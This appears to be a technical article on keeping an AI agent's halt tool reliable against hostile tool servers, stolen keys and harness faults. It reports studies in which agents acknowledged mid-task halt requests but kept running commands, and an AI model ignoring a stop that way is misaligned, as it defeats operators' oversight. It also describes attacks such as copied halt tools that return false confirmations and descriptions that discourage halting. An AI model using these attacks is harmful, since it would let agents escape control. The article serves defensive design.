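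The operator therefore has to pin every definition that reaches the model. If a tool changes, the host has to keep its new description out of the model's context, because only blocking calls to the tool would leave the false rule there. The host should also keep out the description of a newly added tool, because it has no pin to check that description against.

This creates work for whoever reviews the changes. If each tool changes twice a year (an invented rate), a host with ten tools would need 20 approvals a year, and a host with 300 tools would need 600, or about 50 a month. A reviewer with 50 requests a month may start approving them without reading them. A company could reduce the number of approvals by updating its servers on a fixed schedule and reviewing all the changes together. The reviewer should still read each change in full, because a false rule about stopping may be only one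 sentence in a long description.

The copied definition in the table is the most direct threat to a halt tool. The notes server could offer an exact copy of `halt_task`, including the operator's valid signature, and return a false confirmation when the agent calls it. In jkelly-dev1's test, a pin tied to the name that a server gave itself accepted an identical tool from an impostor, but a pin tied to the command that the host uses to start the server did not. Sharif's draft lets an author include a web address in the signature so that hosts can detect a copy, but does not require it. The invoice company's pin is safe from this attack because it uses the identifier that the host assigned to the control server.

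### Stolen keys and revocation

A thief with the operator's private key could sign a version of `halt_task` whose description tells the agent to halt only after it has approved every invoice, and the signature check would pass. To deliver it, the thief would also have to control what the control server sends, but that is no extra obstacle if the operator kept the key on that server. The pin check would still detect the change, so it is worth using both. A host that automatically accepts every validly signed update loses this second check.

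After a key is stolen, the operator has to revoke it by telling every host to stop accepting it. With Assay, the operator removes the key from each host's policy file, and any host that is missed will still accept the stolen key. In Sharif's draft, the trust authority publishes a signed list of revoked credentials, and hosts refresh their copy every five minutes by default. Hosts have to find this list through the authority, because a hostile server could otherwise direct them to a false one. The draft requires hosts to check for revocation only at the highest trust level.

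Replacing a key without interruption is also difficult. Sharif recommends letting hosts accept both the old and new credentials for a while, so that a company can update its systems gradually. This is sensible for a routine replacement, but after a theft the thief could use the old key until that period ended.

An attacker can also reuse an old signature without stealing a key. Assay's format doesn't protect against this, and the signature doesn't cover the date next to it. If an early version of `halt_task` had a vague description that the agent often ignored, an attacker who controlled the control server could restore that version with its valid signature. The pin would also catch this.

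### When the halt tool fails its own check

A security check that fails closed blocks whatever it can't verify. This is the right response for the notes server's tools, because the agent can reconcile invoices without them. But if the host removes `halt_task` because its definition fails the check, the agent keeps working with no halt tool. The probability v that the model can see the tool falls to zero, and so does the chance of a successful halt. An attacker without a signing key could therefore disable the tool by corrupting its definition in any way.

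A forgotten renewal or a network failure could also remove the halt tool from every agent in a company at once. Sharif's credentials have expiry dates, and a host must reject one that has expired. If a host checks for revocation and can't reach the trust authority, it must also reject the credential unless it has a recent answer stored.

Keeping a definition that has failed its check isn't safe either, because an attacker may have changed it to discourage halting. The host could instead show the model its stored copy of the approved definition. That would restore the right wording, but the failed check may mean that an attacker has taken over the control server, in which case a halt call might do nothing.

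If a halt tool's definition fails the check, just removing the tool is not enough. The host should refuse to start new runs until the definition passes, and pause any run already under way with its records intact. The harness can do this without the control server. The drawback is that a forgotten renewal could hold up a morning's invoices. The company can make this less likely by setting a reminder well before the credential expires and testing each new signature on a spare host before installing the update.

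## Stopping an agent from outside the model

When the definition of `halt_task` fails its check, the harness can pause the invoice run without involving the model. An operator can build every stop this way, using ordinary code that doesn't interpret tool descriptions. Perez argues that a stop must rest on controls the agent can't alter, disable or get around. Someone or something still has to decide to end the run.

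### A halt tool built into the host

The smallest change is to move the halt tool from the control server into the host. The host then supplies the definition from its own code, handles the call and writes the result, so no server can intercept a genuine halt call or falsely confirm it. If the host also shows the tool at every step, v and r are close to 1, and the chance that a needed halt succeeds is about c × e.

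The model still decides whether to call the halt tool, so a hostile tool description can discourage it from calling a built-in halt tool as easily as one provided by a server.

### Asking a running agent to stop

An operator could ask the agent to stop and rely on it to comply. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* compares this approach with enforcement and proposes the Recuse Signal, a standard line of text that a computer system sends to tell an AI agent to keep out or stop. Like robots.txt, the file a website uses to ask web crawlers to avoid parts of the site, the signal does not block anything.

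In the access-time experiments, agents logged in to a remote server to check its free disk space, and a banner told automated agents to leave. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each withdrew in all five attempts, and the coding agent Claude Code withdrew in both of its attempts. Without the banner, the two OpenAI models always completed the task. When the instructions said the owner had authorised the check, GPT-4o went ahead in four of five attempts, while the other agents still withdrew. A larger round tested five models 20 times each.

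The mid-task experiments used a four-step health check of the server. After an agent's first or second command, the researcher sent a halt, either at the end of the command's output or as a message in the conversation. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stopped in none of 40 runs. The researcher then repeated the test on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, placing the halt in the command's output.

| Model | Withdrew at login | Stopped mid-task |
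|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20, and 0 of 20 in the repeat |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 of 20 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 of the 3 attempts where it registered the banner | Not tested |

The two OpenAI models acknowledged the halt in all 20 runs where it came as a message and in none of the 20 where it came in the output. In both cases they kept working, running about 2.5 more commands on average. Compliance at login poorly predicted compliance later, since Gemini withdrew at login less often than either OpenAI model but was the only one that stopped mid-task.

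The strict scoring counted an agent as not stopping if it finished its last harmless commands and then reported the halt. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash are also old models, and newer ones stopped far more often in *ShutdownMod*, where their instructions named the operator.

When a milder banner only asked agents to slow down or gave a warning, they correctly never withdrew. But they didn't slow down measurably either, and in 100 attempts no agent passed the warning on to its operator.

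### Ending the loop in the harness

The study then added to the harness an interceptor that searches every tool result for the halt line and ends the loop when it finds it. On a simulated task, six models each did 20 runs with the interceptor and 20 without. The interceptor stopped all 120 runs. Without it, the agents stopped in 28 of 120, or 23%. Gemini 2.5 Flash accounted for 20 of those 28, and no other model, including the newer Claude Sonnet 5, stopped more than five times. In 60 runs with no halt line, the interceptor never stopped an agent.

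Once the interceptor finds the line, the model gets no further turn, so the perfect score doesn't measure how the models behave. It only confirms that the code worked with the ways six models call tools. The 23% doesn't purely measure disobedience either, because an agent that ignores an unsigned order may be sensibly wary of a forgery.

The interceptor has no such caution. If the invoice company used it unchanged, the notes server could put the halt line in a tool result and end any run that called it. The operator should send the signal through a channel that no tool server can write to. A complete stop could then work like this:

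1. The operator sets a stop flag for one run in the host, or sends a signed stop request that the host checks.
2. The harness reads the flag before every call to the model and before every tool call. Once the flag is set, it makes no more of either.
3. The harness withdraws open approval requests and stops any helper agents.
4. The harness kills commands that are still running, along with any processes they started.
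5. The ledger and other systems refuse further changes from that run.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends similar rules and describes a failure at step 4. When somebody pressed Ctrl-C during a 30-second command, the harness immediately reported "aborted before completion". But the command kept running and took effect in all three attempts, and the harness then exited with the code that normally means success.

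Widely used software has similar faults. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK, using small programs with no model. An operator would expect nothing more to take effect once a run has paused for approval, timed out or received a cancellation. None of the six fully met this expectation. In some, a tool's action took effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled.

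In five of the frameworks, a pause for approval stopped only the part of the run that was waiting, while other actions in the same step went through. Khan saw this in 215 of 1,200 runs with real models. On more natural tasks, models tended to make changes one at a time, so the fault rarely occurred.

A halt call could run into the same problem, although Khan didn't test one. If the invoice agent requests `halt_task` and `approve_invoice` in one reply, a harness that runs both at once might approve the invoice while it is stopping. The harness should check each reply for a halt call before running anything and, if it finds one, drop every other call in that reply.

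### Blocking effects and withdrawing credentials

Khan's remedy, SoundGate, is a separate program that has to approve every action with an outside effect before it happens. After a run is cancelled, SoundGate refuses anything else from that run. In Khan's tests, it blocked every fault on all six frameworks and added about a millisecond to each write. SoundGate can't stop a tool that reaches an outside system, such as a bank, without going through it, and Khan doesn't claim to defend against malicious tools.

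If the operator revokes the invoice agent's credentials, the ledger and the bank can reject its next request even while the agent and the harness are still running. Each run should have its own credentials, because revoking a set shared with the payroll job would stop payroll as well.

Work that an agent has already started can continue after its login is revoked. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a task that puts a message in a queue before the shutdown. The controlling program then receives confirmation that the task was cancelled, revokes the login and detects that the process has exited, but a remote worker can still act on the message. For the invoice company, the message could be a payment scheduled for Friday.

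Their solution first retires the run's authority, so nobody can issue new permissions under it. It then adds a "fence" at each system that could still act, to block later actions under the old authority. In their tests, a late action got through in two runs with only a cancellation and in one that retired the authority without a fence. It failed in the two runs that used both measures, as well as in a test with a restart and one with a leftover process. These are a handful of scripted cases, and a fence works only where the receiving system supports it. If a company's bank doesn't support fences, the company would have to ask the bank to hold the payments.

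### Confirming that the run has stopped

The table applies Zhu and Wang's analysis to the invoice run and adds the halt tool's own reply.

| What the operator sees | What it shows | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| `halt_task` returns "stopped" | Some server or program returned that text | The whole run continues |
| The file server acknowledges a cancellation | It received the request | It finishes marking the batch as approved |
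| The agent's process has exited | That process has ended | The bank makes payments already scheduled |
| The ledger rejects the agent's login | That login no longer works | A queued job or another login changes the ledger |

A separate program should therefore check the state of the process, the host's record of tool calls since the stop, and the ledger. It should check all three again after the longest command could have finished, because a command can still take effect after the first check. In the harness test, the command's process would still have been running five seconds after Ctrl-C, but its effect would not yet have appeared.

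Zhu and Wang's protocol can report that the old authority is closed, that it is still open, or that there isn't enough evidence to tell. It never counts a timeout as success. The invoice company's dashboard should likewise show "unknown" if the ledger doesn't respond.

*When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) proposes a similar check for agents that claim to have finished a task. The agent submits its evidence, and an ordinary program compares it with a record that nobody can alter. The record used to confirm a halt should come from the host and the ledger, because the server that answered the call may have returned a false reply.

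### Keeping hostile descriptions away from the model

An outside stop leaves c unchanged. To protect the agent's own decision, the operator has to keep hostile descriptions out of its context.

The host can start by limiting what each server contributes. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) proposes that the host check outside servers before admitting them and restrict which of their tools the agent can use. Its example is an email server that also offers a tool for deleting every message. The invoice company could admit only the notes server's `save` tool, though `save` could still carry a false rule about stopping.

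A host can also choose tools for each task. In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) turn the user's request into a temporary permit that lists the allowed kinds of action and their limits. A gateway shows the model only the tools that fit the permit, then checks each call against it.

Filtering the tool list alone helped only moderately. Three open-weight models proposed unsafe calls in 50–93% of attack tasks when they saw every tool, and in 44–70% when they saw the filtered list. When the gateway also checked the calls, it accepted none of the unsafe ones in that test.

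In a fuller test, models wrote the permits as well. Across 198 trials with an attack or an ambiguous request, the system accepted 40 unsafe drafts for review but carried out no unsafe actions. That result is less impressive because the system also completed none of the 108 legitimate requests directly, although it turned 36 into drafts.

A filter could protect the invoice agent by removing the notes server's definitions, including a false rule about stopping, since reconciling invoices doesn't require notes. But like tool retrieval, it could also remove `halt_task`, which the request doesn't mention. Zhu and Wang prove that a faulty permit can't reveal a tool that the company's standing policy forbids, but they acknowledge that it can hide an allowed one. The host should therefore exempt control tools from the filter.

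If the job does need notes, the operator can connect the notes server to a second agent with its own context. That agent would see only the notes tools, and the invoice agent would send it text to save. The host would return only "saved" or "failed" to the invoice agent, so no text from the notes server would reach it. If the invoice agent had to read old notes, hostile text could reach it through them, though Syed and Yasaei's results suggest that most models would follow such text less often in a note than in a tool definition.

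Separation can make other work harder. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) measured the effect of restricting information flow between servers.

| Flow between servers | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| With the user's permission | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| None | 8.7% | 61.8% |

An instruction telling the model not to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation lowered attack success only to 47.2%. The experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all old models, and did not test descriptions that discourage halting. At one point, the paper also attributes the 8.7% figure to its own proposed defence, although that defence asks the user's permission by default. The invoice company would probably have a smaller drop in completed tasks, because it could isolate the notes server and leave the file server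 connected.

### Which layer each defence protects

Rostamzadeh and colleagues sort 49 attacks by the layer of an MCP system that should stop each one first, and name a fallback layer for each. If a tool turns malicious after approval, for example, the registry is the main defence, but the host is the fallback because the registry checked only the harmless version. They then judge which of the attacks each of 13 existing defences could address. The middle column below applies their layers to a halt tool, which they did not study.

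| Layer | Ways to protect a halt | Highest coverage by one defence |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Training and instructions on when to halt | 44% |
| Host | Reserved names, always-loaded control tools, harness stop, separate contexts | 38% |
| Client software that connects to servers | Recording which connection each result came from | 36% |
| Server | Refusing changes after the operator withdraws credentials | 50% |
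| Network | Cutting or logging connections | 50% |
| Registry and supply chain | Checking publishers and signed definitions | 100% |

These percentages come from judgements about what each defence is designed to do, not from tests. Most of the protections for a halt tool belong in the host, where no existing defence covers more than 38% of the attacks. The network layer has the least coverage overall, since ten of the 13 defences cover no attacks there. According to the paper's text, only one product covers any network attacks, but its table lists two others at 25%.

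None of the 13 defences covers control-flow hijacking, in which an attacker redirects an agent's sequence of steps, often so that it skips checks. Of the 49 attacks, this is probably the closest to suppressing a halt.

Rostamzadeh and colleagues give the registry the job of stopping look-alike tools, an attack they call tool shadowing. The host is a better place to stop look-alikes of a company's private halt tool, because a public registry has no record that the company has reserved the name `halt_task`.

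### Combining two ways to stop

Write p for the chance that the agent stops itself through the halt tool when it should, and q for the chance that an outside stop works. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

If p is 0.2, as in the crowded catalogue of the first section, and q has an invented value of 0.95, the result is 1 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.96. The outside stop alone would give 0.95.

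An outside stop is not independent of the agent's halt tool if the same fault can defeat both. A halt call and the operator's stop flag might both rely on a harness function that fails to kill running commands. The same false confirmation might mislead both the agent and a monitor that reads its messages. An attacker who broke into the host could disable both the halt tool and the outside stop, although the attacker considered here controls only the notes server.

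To allow for this, q in the formula should be the chance that the outside stop works when the halt tool has failed. If q is only 0.5, the result falls to 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Revoking the agent's credentials from a separate machine makes the outside stop and the halt tool less dependent on each other, because revocation doesn't rely on the harness.

### Whether an outside stop makes the halt tool unnecessary

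A halt tool can still help when outside code stops the agent more reliably than the agent stops itself, because the outside stop depends on somebody or something outside the model noticing the problem in time. A q of 0.95 assumes that this almost always happens. Let n be the chance of noticing in time and s the chance that the stop then works, so that q = n × s. If s is 0.95 and n is only 0.3, both invented figures, q is about 0.29. Adding a halt tool with p = 0.2 raises the overall chance of stopping the agent to 0.43, and a well-protected one with p = 0.8 raises it to 0.86, again assuming independence.

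Automatic monitors can increase n. Perez cites a study in which agents drifted in small steps towards breaking a rule, and a simple monitor flagged most violations three or four steps in advance. The invoice company could write a rule that pauses the run when several invoices from one supplier show a new bank account. That rule would catch the forty changed accounts without the agent's help, but only if somebody had thought of it beforehand.

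The agent reads every invoice and might notice a problem that no rule covers, such as an order approved by someone who had already left the company. It may be the only one to look at that invoice before the bank pays it. The agent's halt call should therefore set the same flag as the operator's stop request, so that the harness carries out the stop once the agent has decided to halt. The operator can then turn the agent's reason for halting into a new rule for the monitor. That rule would catch the same problem in a later run even if a hostile description kept the agent from halting.
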